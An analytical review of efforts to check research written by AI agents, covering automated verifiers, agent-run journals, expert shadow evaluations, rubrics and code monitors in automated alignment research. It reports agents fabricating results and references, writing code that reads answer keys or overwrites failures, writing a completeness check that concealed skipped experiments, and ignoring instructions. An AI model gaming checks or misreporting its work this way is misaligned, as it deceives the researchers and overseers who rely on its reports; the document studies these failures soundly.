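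The APE papers probably have a similar structure. One system produced them all, so they may share features that a verifier consistently misjudges, and 1,000 verdicts on them may provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent verdicts would. A 10% error rate would also be high for deciding which policy evaluations a government can rely on.

### What the verifier found in the 1,000 papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have since run an automated scan of all 1,000 papers. According to *The Economist*, as quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), the scan found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result.

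The first finding is weak evidence, because a verifier that raises enough false alarms will find something wrong with any paper. The second holds up better. Let $p$ be the true share of papers with a severe error, $r$ the chance that the verifier flags such a paper, and $f$ the chance that it flags a paper without one. Then

$$0.842 = rp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.842 - f}{r - f}.$$

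The table uses an assumed $r$ of 0.99, which is plausible even with interference because the verifier has to find only one severe error per paper.

| Share of sound papers wrongly flagged ($f$) | Estimated share with a severe error ($p$) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 85% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 38% |

Even if the verifier wrongly flagged half of the sound papers, about 700 of the 1,000 would have a severe error. An expert review of perhaps 50 flagged papers would show whether false alarms are common enough to change this conclusion. The result also suggests that the automated reviews and code audits the project ran while producing the papers worked poorly.

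Refine checked 100 human-written papers, chosen at random from those accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. It used several frontier models, and a human reviewer looked over the results for serious errors. One paper in ten had at least one grave error. *The Economist* warns that this check is not directly comparable with the scan of the APE papers. The reviewer may have discarded false alarms that the APE scan left in, and the journal papers had already passed peer review. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 10% and 84%.

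Running the code reveals many smaller problems. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the calculations in 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be trivial, so this figure doesn't mean that most published economics is wrong.

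When a rerun disagrees with the original, the original may be wrong. Cowen's extract from *The Economist* also describes a study in which Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. The AI and human work caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, and the human share grew as the models improved. So as research agents improve, a checker can less safely assume that the published number is correct.

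### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors are useful for validating a verifier only if the verifier finds natural errors about as well. Models found SciCoQA's synthetic mismatches more easily than its real ones, which is a reason to doubt that it will. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* calls this its most important limitation, because nobody knows whether the errors that models miss are rare or common in real papers. It suggests that researchers would ideally weight the results by how often each type of error occurs in a random sample of papers.

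For CRED, natural errors outside the codebook are a particular worry. If they make up a share $u$ of all errors, then

$$\text{recall on natural errors} = (1-u)\,r_{\text{in}} + u\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

With 99% recall on types in the codebook, 40% on other types and $u = 0.3$, overall recall would be about 81%. The 40% and the 0.3 are invented, and experts would have to read a sample of papers without the codebook to estimate them.

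Planted errors also tend to be small and self-contained. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks papers, tested its auditor on a machine-learning paper by changing citations and widening claims. One edit changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate" in the abstract. A checker can find this by comparing the abstract with the results. The edits never changed a number, so the test gives little evidence of whether the auditor would notice wrong results, or code that doesn't implement the method.

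Natural errors can run through a whole argument. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked several AI models to check published theory papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct. One paper defined a "bubble" inconsistently throughout, and under the standard definition its economic model has no bubbles. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no AI model located a true error in any of the four papers without substantial human guidance. Four papers are a small sample, and the test came before the July model that reached 99% on CRED. But the AI models' training data could have included published corrections, which should have made the task easier.

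*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents a larger collection of natural errors, SPOT, which has 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than about 21% of them. SPOT dates from 2025, when recall on planted errors was also low, so the result doesn't show how large the gap between planted and natural errors is now. Running current verifiers on both SPOT and CRED would be a cheap way to measure it, although published corrections may have entered the newer models' training data.

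How a test presents its material can also affect the results. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an automated auditor that abstained on short test cases but flagged missing evidence on full papers. For a pilot, two annotators labelled five full papers on their own time, which shows how small such samples can be when experts work unpaid.

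False alarms may also be more common outside a benchmark. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The detailed checks covered 659 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first alleged error was a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and he found the proposed correction barely readable. Durrett concludes that experts ended up spending their time fixing the AI's errors. Torrey didn't check a random sample, so his examples can't be used to estimate what share of the other claims were correct.

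### From regressions to machine-learning code

Policy evaluations suit a codebook unusually well because so many of them use the same few designs. *AI One-Shot Papers*, a summary of work by the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, reports that 64.2% of 592 APE papers used difference-in-differences or the related event-study design. Another 20% used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Economists have studied for decades how these designs go wrong, and one list of errors can apply to hundreds of papers.

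A machine-learning paper usually proposes its own method. A codebook could list errors that recur across papers, such as letting test data into the training set or tuning the new method more carefully than the baselines. But no general codebook would contain the criterion that the average must persist between batches, because somebody has to read the one paper it comes from to write it.

Researchers also don't know which errors are most common in machine learning, so they can't easily weight a set of planted errors to match the real mix. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used language models to look for errors in published AI papers, cites an earlier manual assessment of machine-learning experiments that covered only 49 papers.

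Loose specifications also make errors hard to plant, because a planted error must clearly contradict the paper. Using a batch average is an error if the paper says "subtract a running average", but a permissible choice if it says only "normalise the rewards". Planted errors will therefore cluster in the parts of a method that the paper specifies clearly, which are also the easiest to check. Recall measured this way will probably be too high for the vague parts, where experts most often have to settle disputes.

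The contrast with economics shouldn't be overstated. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that difference-in-differences looks mechanical but takes careful judgment to use well, and that automated systems will favour it because it looks easy. Errors are easier to plant in machine-learning code, though. A researcher with a trusted implementation can make many small changes, run each version, and keep those that alter the method without crashing. The trusted implementation takes the most work, because an expert has to confirm that it is faithful before anyone plants errors in it.

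### Claims that no verifier can settle

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's ideal is that "anything that can be verified, should be verified", which they distinguish from what can't be verified even in principle. The claims in their Census example all have a ground truth, including that the data came from the Census Bureau and that the regression gives 15 points.

The claim that the policy caused the change can't be checked directly against the data or code. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that did not. If employment rose from 60% to 66% with the policy and from 58% to 61% without it, the estimated effect is $6 - 3 = 3$ percentage points. This assumes that employment in the place that adopted the policy would also have risen by 3 points without it. Similar trends in the two places beforehand make this assumption more credible,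 and a verifier can check for them. But nobody observed what would have happened without the policy in the place that adopted it, and planting an error can't reveal it.

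## A Society of AI Scientists and checking by other agents

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested their verifiers on planted errors, then used the verifiers to scan 1,000 agent-written papers. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies and reviewing one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents caught far more problems when they read or ran the code than when they read only the paper.

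### How the agents checked one another

People in the laboratories chose topics and set up hardware and budgets, but were meant to leave coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most experiments trained or probed open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, or about 2,050 numbers per study. A person who spent one minute on each number would need 32,000 hours, about 16 years of full-time work. A program can compare each number with its listed source almost instantly. A ledger also makes it easier to catch misattributed numbers like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, because each entry points to one source. The agent still has to pick the right source.

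Agents also ran audits that recomputed headline findings from the saved output files. The audits reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents reported their outputs accurately, but not that their code was faithful.

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. Starace and colleagues assumed that an expert costs $100 an hour, and at that rate four cents would buy a little over one second of an expert's time.

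### Text-only referees and code readers

The journal's referees read only the text of each paper. The table shows how they did on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on the corrected versions.

| | Referees raised the objection | Referees did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed drafts | 11 | 5 |
| Corrected versions | 10 | 6 |

The referees' balanced accuracy was 53%, where guessing gives 50%. If 30% of a journal's submissions had such a flaw, then with these error rates an objection would raise the chance that a submission is flawed only to 32%, and the lack of an objection would lower it only to 26%. Sixteen pairs are a small sample, but the referees would have to be much more accurate than this to be useful.

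The objections to the corrected versions had some basis, because those versions disclosed the limitation. According to the journal's editor, itself an agent, text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Authors who admit a weakness then get much the same review as authors who hide it, so they have little reason to admit it.

When the credits that paid for the referees ran out, the editor read the code of three queued submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in each:

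- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

An audit that started from the output files could have passed all three papers, because the files would already contain the inflated results. Three papers are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if the editor had picked them at random, a result of three out of three would be just about compatible with a true rate of around 30%.

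A hundred seconds after the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than a reader's opinion of the code because it measures how much the flaw affected accuracy.

A guest editor did something similar on a larger scale, turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The labels were therefore informative but unreliable. An editor who acted only on major criticisms would have been wrong about half of them and would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion. These figures don't mean that 101 papers failed,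 because several criticisms can concern the same paper. Some of the scripts may also have been wrong. Still, the text-only referees raised many good questions, and running scripts separated those from the rest at little cost.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. In the blinded comparison that Maier describes, two Gemini models read agent studies and matched human preprints with author names removed, and scored the agents' work about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour. But both models judged only the text, and when the researchers tested 21 set-ups of text-only judges on text with its words scrambled, every one failed this sanity check. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured replication process.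 Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

### ResearchArena

In ResearchArena, the experiment in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, researchers at Cornell University had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. The resulting 117 papers cost about $9 each. The researchers compared reviews based only on a paper's text with reviews that included its code, and people also inspected every paper.

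The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that reads only the manuscript, scored each paper from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers, including their own, with access to the code, logs and results. They could read these files but not change them, so a reviewer couldn't alter the evidence. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together and recorded three types of failure:

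- **Fabricated results:** the paper's numbers contradict the output files, or the paper describes components or settings that don't match the code. The researchers counted fake references separately.
- **Underpowered experiments:** the agent used too few datasets, models or repeated runs to support a conclusion.
- **Plan mismatch:** the agent left out experiments or comparisons that it had planned.

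| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, text only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their files or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers with a plan mismatch | 18% | 21% | 33% |

An automated reviewer that read only the text scored Claude Code's papers about as high as the average human submission to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. But this reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad. On 200 human papers, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while the conference's own reviewers had scored them 1.52 points above.

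The drop in scores may not be an effect of seeing the code, because the reviewers with code access were also different systems with different instructions, and they varied widely in severity. Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. Kimi Code scored all three agents' papers higher than the text-only reviewer had, so with three reviewers like it, the scores would have gone up. A cleaner experiment would give the same reviewer the same papers with and without the code.

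One Claude Code paper about compilers claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The reviewers had instructions to check the paper against its code and results, yet they gave it an average score of 5.33, well above Claude Code's overall average. Access to the code evidently didn't ensure that they noticed the problem or lowered the score because of it.

The reviewers with code access did better with a Kimi Code paper on adapting vision models. Its code generated results by drawing random values around prewritten benchmark statistics instead of using real model outputs. These reviewers gave the paper 2.67, while the text-only reviewer gave it 4.40. A ledger might not have exposed the fabrication, because the invented numbers could have matched the result files.

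The rates of contradiction combine wrong numbers with missing or altered methods, so they don't show how often the code was unfaithful. An agent can also get a low rate by attempting less. Codex planned about six experiments per paper, against 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a small pilot study. A check that only looks for mismatches would favour such caution even when the experiments are too small to be useful. The agents are several generations old, and newer ones may fail at quite different rates.

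### Records that make a later check cheaper

Someone reading an agent's code spends much of the time tracking down details such as which script produced a table, what settings the script used and whether a later run replaced the table. The agent has this information while it is working and can record it with little effort.

A check may be impossible without the right materials, however much is spent on it. Of the 92 AutoSOTA repositories that Shen and colleagues couldn't verify, 79 lacked a dataset or trained model. One of the repositories they kept had a saved web page in place of the trained model file. Their system could run only the last stage of that experiment, and got a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. They couldn't tell whether the reported score was wrong. By contrast, Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace the numbers in agents' papers without rerunning any agent, because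 the benchmark had published each agent's complete working directory.

An agent can also keep records to help a later checker. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that saves its plans before running the experiments that use them, so a checker can see whether the question changed after the results came in. The agent can add to its records but not rewrite them. A checker can regenerate every reported number, table and figure from one starting point, without using an AI model.

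Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, built record-keeping into a workflow called Paper-replication. The agent first lists the results it has to reproduce, called targets. For each target, it writes down a rule for accepting the result before judging it. It then has to save:

- a log of the run that produced the result;
- links from the result to the code, settings and random seed, and to the passages in the paper that justify them;
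- a comparison with the paper's result;
- the place where the result appears in the final report.

Programs outside the agent check that these records exist and agree with one another. They also compare digital fingerprints of the files to detect whether the code has changed since the run or the agent has copied a figure from the paper. The agent can't mark the replication complete until every target passes.

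In the running-average example, the records should lead an expert from the formula in the paper to the function that implements it, and to the settings used in the run. The expert would then see within minutes that the function uses the batch average. In the formula for the cost of a check, this reduces the reading time $R$, which has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{find}} + R_{\text{judge}}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert takes ten hours to read a repository and spends seven of them finding the relevant code. If records cut those seven hours to one, $R$ falls from ten hours to four. The expert still has to learn the method and decide what matters, so $L$ and $W$ fall much less. Hans and Bilionis measured how long the agents took (between 1.2 and 13 hours per replication), but not how long an expert would take to check the result.

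The saving also depends on whether the expert trusts the agent's links. The programs can confirm that a link exists, but not that the linked code implements the passage. Because the links start from the paper, they may also miss steps that exist only in the code, such as the sigmoid in SciCoQA's FiLM example.

Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow with Codex on four papers, with three runs each. The agent recorded 158 targets and marked all of them as matched. The researchers then compared 39 numerical results with fixed thresholds, based mostly on the accuracy the original papers reported. Two results exceeded their thresholds, one with an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and the other with 16.4% against 10%. The workflow accepted both because the agent had written the acceptance rules itself.

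The agent's choices also varied between runs. It divided one paper into 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third. For another paper, it used the same type of acceptance rule in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims, sometimes treating a claim as a number to match and sometimes as a general pattern.

A perfect completion rate therefore means little until someone has reviewed the targets and the rules. Reviewing them seems a good use of expert time, because a list of eight or even 25 targets is much shorter than a repository. An expert could also write the rules before the agent starts, so that the agent doesn't set its own standard.

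### What the records leave unchecked

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that records should tie each claim to its evidence, not just log prompts, tool calls and timestamps. But a claim can be tied to real evidence that doesn't support it, and interpretation was the weakest part of the work in *A Society of AI Scientists*.

The most common mistake that Maier reports was treating a null result, where an experiment finds no statistically significant effect, as proof that no effect existed. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% did this. The withdrawn paper shows why this is wrong. Its two accuracy figures, 91.7% and 64.6%, would fit 44 and 31 correct answers on a 48-question test. If guessing gets half the questions right, 31 out of 48 falls just short of significance. But the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50%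 to 77%, so the method might be useless or fairly good. The conclusion of such a paper can therefore be wrong even if every number is correct and the code does what the paper describes.

In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A model provider returns these errors when it receives too many requests. The errors were real outputs of the experiment, so a ledger could have linked every point on the plot to the right file. A checker would have to open the files and ask why the model had stopped answering to see the mistake.

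Text-only checks can still catch some of these problems. A referee can notice an overclaimed null result by comparing the abstract with the reported statistics, without seeing the code. Referees at the agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions, but the true share could be quite different because they often objected to corrected papers.

### How much of the checking people checked

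Maier's account of *A Society of AI Scientists* doesn't mention people rechecking any of the agents' audits, reviews or code readings. Without a rechecked sample, we can't tell how many flawed studies the agents passed. Agreement among the agents is only limited evidence that a study is sound, because about two-thirds of them ran on Claude models, and models from one family share blind spots. MoltJournal, another journal for agents, tries to draw its reviewers from different model families (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*).

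The studies, code, data and reviews are all public, so outside experts could still check a sample. Confirming a reported flaw would often be quick. For example, anyone who can program could probably confirm in minutes that a script overwrites failed attempts. Checking a study in which the agents found no flaws would take much longer, but experts would need to check such studies to learn how often the agents miss flaws.

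People did far more of the checking in ResearchArena, where two researchers inspected all 117 papers. If each spent an hour per paper, which is only a guess, the inspection took 234 expert-hours. At the same rate, inspecting 936 studies would take nearly 1,900 expert-hours. The two researchers worked together, so their inspection doesn't show how often two people working separately would disagree. They also had the automated reviews in front of them, which may have influenced what they found.

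The published results show how often papers failed, but not what share of the failures each reviewing agent caught. The researchers have released both the 351 reviews and their inspection results, so someone could match the two to estimate each agent's precision and recall without experts having to reread the papers.

Other groups have also produced more papers than they could read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that its authors couldn't review its runs fast enough to keep up. It also cites ScientistTwo, a system that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read only 33. Human reviewers miss most inserted errors and agree with each other only weakly, so the paper doesn't treat their review as a gold standard. But it notes that they lose reputation when they accept flawed work, which makes them accountable in a way that current agents aren't.

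## New research graded by the people who know the question

In a replication, the published paper sets the method before the agent starts. An agent doing new research writes the method description itself, often after running the code, so it can change the description to match the code. Suppose an agent sets out to test whether a memory across batches helps training. Its code subtracts the batch average by mistake, and its paper then describes the subtraction as part of the method. The code matches the paper, but the study no longer tests whether the memory helps.

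A checker can still compare the study with the plan the agent recorded before running anything. But researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the researchers amended their own plan after seeing the results of three runs, and disclosed the change. Only someone who knows the problem can judge whether a change was reasonable and whether the finished work answers the question, and for a new question there may be only a handful of such people.

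### The shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't yet public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

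Blind peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

One paper, Personas, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. It calls for a detector that can warn, without the right answers, when new data have made such a model less accurate.

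The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the results as conference reviewers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of API credit, GPU time and web access. Beforehand, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the authors would rate a paper a weak accept or better, and the authors rejected both papers.

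| | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own GPU machines. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and all the code and found no sign that the papers misrepresented results. Helper agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

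Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, found one mismatch in the text, where the main section described one statistical test and the appendix described another. His other objections required knowledge of the field. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. He also recognised the detector the agent recommended as either an existing method or part of one. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noticed that the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. The score could rise even if little else about the model's personality had changed.

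The agents also acknowledged instructions early on and later ignored them. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used the paid AI review that Kirgis and colleagues had provided. A simple program could catch lapses like these, but not the problem that mattered more to the authors, which was that the agents' hand-picked or artificial test data were too narrow to support their conclusions.

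AI reviewers did raise that problem. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the same criticisms as the authors. But it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. It mostly gave a "weak reject", a more lenient rating than either author gave. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the tool can tell good papers from bad ones or just rejects everything.

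They write that this kind of grading takes an expert days, but don't report hours or pay. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, an incentive that few projects could offer at scale. In each run, the agent used roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of its API credit. At the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assumed for PaperBench, a review that took two eight-hour days would cost $1,600, more than the agent's model fees.

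The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which could be a fair criticism or could reflect a preference for his own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Bias probably didn't decide verdicts this clear, but it could affect the verdict on a borderline paper.

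Two questions are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared, but the agent managed its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

### Setting the standard in advance

In a shadow evaluation, every new attempt needs another expert review. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked experts to set the standards in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Before any agent started, the scientists also listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet.

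Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' answers into task descriptions and rubrics. Unlike Replica's model-written rubrics, these drafts then went to the scientists, who corrected them line by line and made 112 edits. One draft defined success as improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. Any careful reader could have spotted that this was vague, and the edited version requires at least four. Another draft stated that a signal inside a chemistry model rises with the model's prediction error. It took someone who knew the paper to add that this is true only if the signal was part of the quantity that training minimised.

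Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, and GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity rubric, which covers fabrication and unsupported claims. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and it reported work the agent had never done in 68.

Kirgis and colleagues found far fewer problems of this kind, partly because they looked for deception, whereas Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch. The agents also differed. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity rubric on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

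Checking the work against the agent's original plan would have exposed some of the failures. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a completeness check that used the script's list instead of the plan. The check reported that all 41 runs had finished, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments.

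The result of zero out of 135 is partly due to a strict rule that a submission had to pass every item. If the grader had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each item on a 50-item rubric, a flawless submission would pass only 36% of the time. Under a looser rule that required 90% of the items, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met the scientists' success conditions on 4 of 15 follow-ups. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader and may have favoured its own work.

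### Whether the rubrics predicted the experts' verdicts

To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues sent each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups, without naming the agents. The authors judged whether each follow-up achieved its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it came near the quality or impact of the original. Lee's team split the answers into 247 separate criticisms and checked whether the rubrics addressed each one and whether the automated grader reached the same verdict. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

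| What the expert judged | Criticisms | Rubrics addressed it | Grader also agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the follow-up achieved its goal | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Quality and impact compared with the original | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. None of the papers in the test came from an agent that had ever met all the scientists' success conditions, so a grader that failed every paper would have agreed with any expert who did the same. Because the test also starts from the experts' criticisms, it can show how many of their objections the rubrics already covered, but not how often the rubrics would fail a paper that the experts would accept. Measuring that would require some good follow-ups, which the test may not have included.

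The sample is also small. Lee and colleagues give a range of 91–100% for the first row, which assumes that the 41 judgments are independent. But at most ten scientists made them, and judgments by the same scientist are probably similar. If each scientist counted as one observation, ten agreements out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

The second row is better evidence that rubrics are useful. The scientists hadn't written their conditions to cover everything a reviewer might object to, yet the rubrics addressed nearly all the weaknesses they later found.

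The rubrics had no item for 18 of the 73 criticisms about quality and impact, and the grader disagreed with the expert on another 20. One expert complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which no item covered. Another objected that a follow-up about modelling the forces between atoms summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, but the grader confidently passed both, pointing out that the paper compared its method with several others. Those comparisons didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

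Lee and colleagues conclude that rubrics can check the conditions a scientist sets, but that judging scientific merit still takes an expert. They report that producing the submissions took 1,942.81 hours of computing and grading them took 62.95, or about 28 minutes per submission. They give no figure for the scientists' hours or pay.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, already had experts available because it tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the group graded the models against the rubric items it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.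 The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings.

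A high-scoring report can still contain mistakes that take an expert a lot of work to find and fix. In an October pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Comparing the report with the data would not have exposed this mistake, just as it would not have exposed the rate-limit errors that other agents plotted as a "collapse".

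Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace expert graders with a model, especially the model that did the work. Using different models may help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* required reviewers from at least two model families other than the agent's. But its only reviews were 20 AI reviews of five papers, and nobody had compared the reviewers' scores with human decisions.

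Hong and colleagues write that evaluating models this way is more work than most benchmarks, but they don't say how many hours the grading took.

### What a rubric written in advance can replace

A list of necessary conditions is better suited to rejecting work than to accepting it. If the integrity grades in *Into the Unknown* were reliable, an expert could have skipped the 114 submissions that failed and read only the other 21. But this saves much reading only if most submissions are bad. The expert could have skipped only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions, and experts will have to read a larger share as agents improve.

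A rubric can also miss a useful result that nobody expected. The Personas agent found that a model could take on the style of a badly behaved AI without behaving badly. Africa counted this as a strength of the paper because earlier work on how bad behaviour spreads during training had led him to expect otherwise. He would have had little reason to put this result in a rubric beforehand.

An expert also can't write a rubric until someone has chosen the question. If an agent chooses its own question, the expert can write criteria before the experiments start only if the agent submits its plan first. Without a plan, the expert would probably do better to read the finished paper and its code than to write criteria that no other study will reuse.

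## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and the use of benchmarks as graders

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it involves finding situations where a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user, and training the model to behave better.

Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to grade each finished paper, and Lee and colleagues needed them to set conditions for each follow-up. Two 2026 studies at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, avoided both by choosing problems where a test score could replace an expert's judgment. In the larger study, first released in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures of small language models by training the models further. The agents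 proposed 1,601 methods, which would have taken an expert about 40 weeks of full-time work to check at one hour each.

### From a proposal to a score

Five agents work on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey that other agents have written. Each of the five repeats the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, then chooses a method.
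2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it can't change once the results are in.
3. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. A second monitor compares the code with the short paper.
4. The agent's program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
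5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to see.

The score comes from three to five benchmarks per failure. The agents know which benchmarks count but never see the test questions. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result $s_0$ and a perfect result of 1 the training has closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

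If a model scored 0.60 before training and 0.80 after it, the method closed half the gap to 1.00. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which favours methods that improve all of them. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 5% of three gaps scores 23%, although the ordinary average is 35%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level scores zero.

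With this set-up, nobody has to grade the methods. Some of the benchmarks still use a language model to grade free-form answers, but judging whether an answer is harmful or sycophantic is usually easier than judging whether a repository implements a method.

### Results on the scored benchmarks and on new tests

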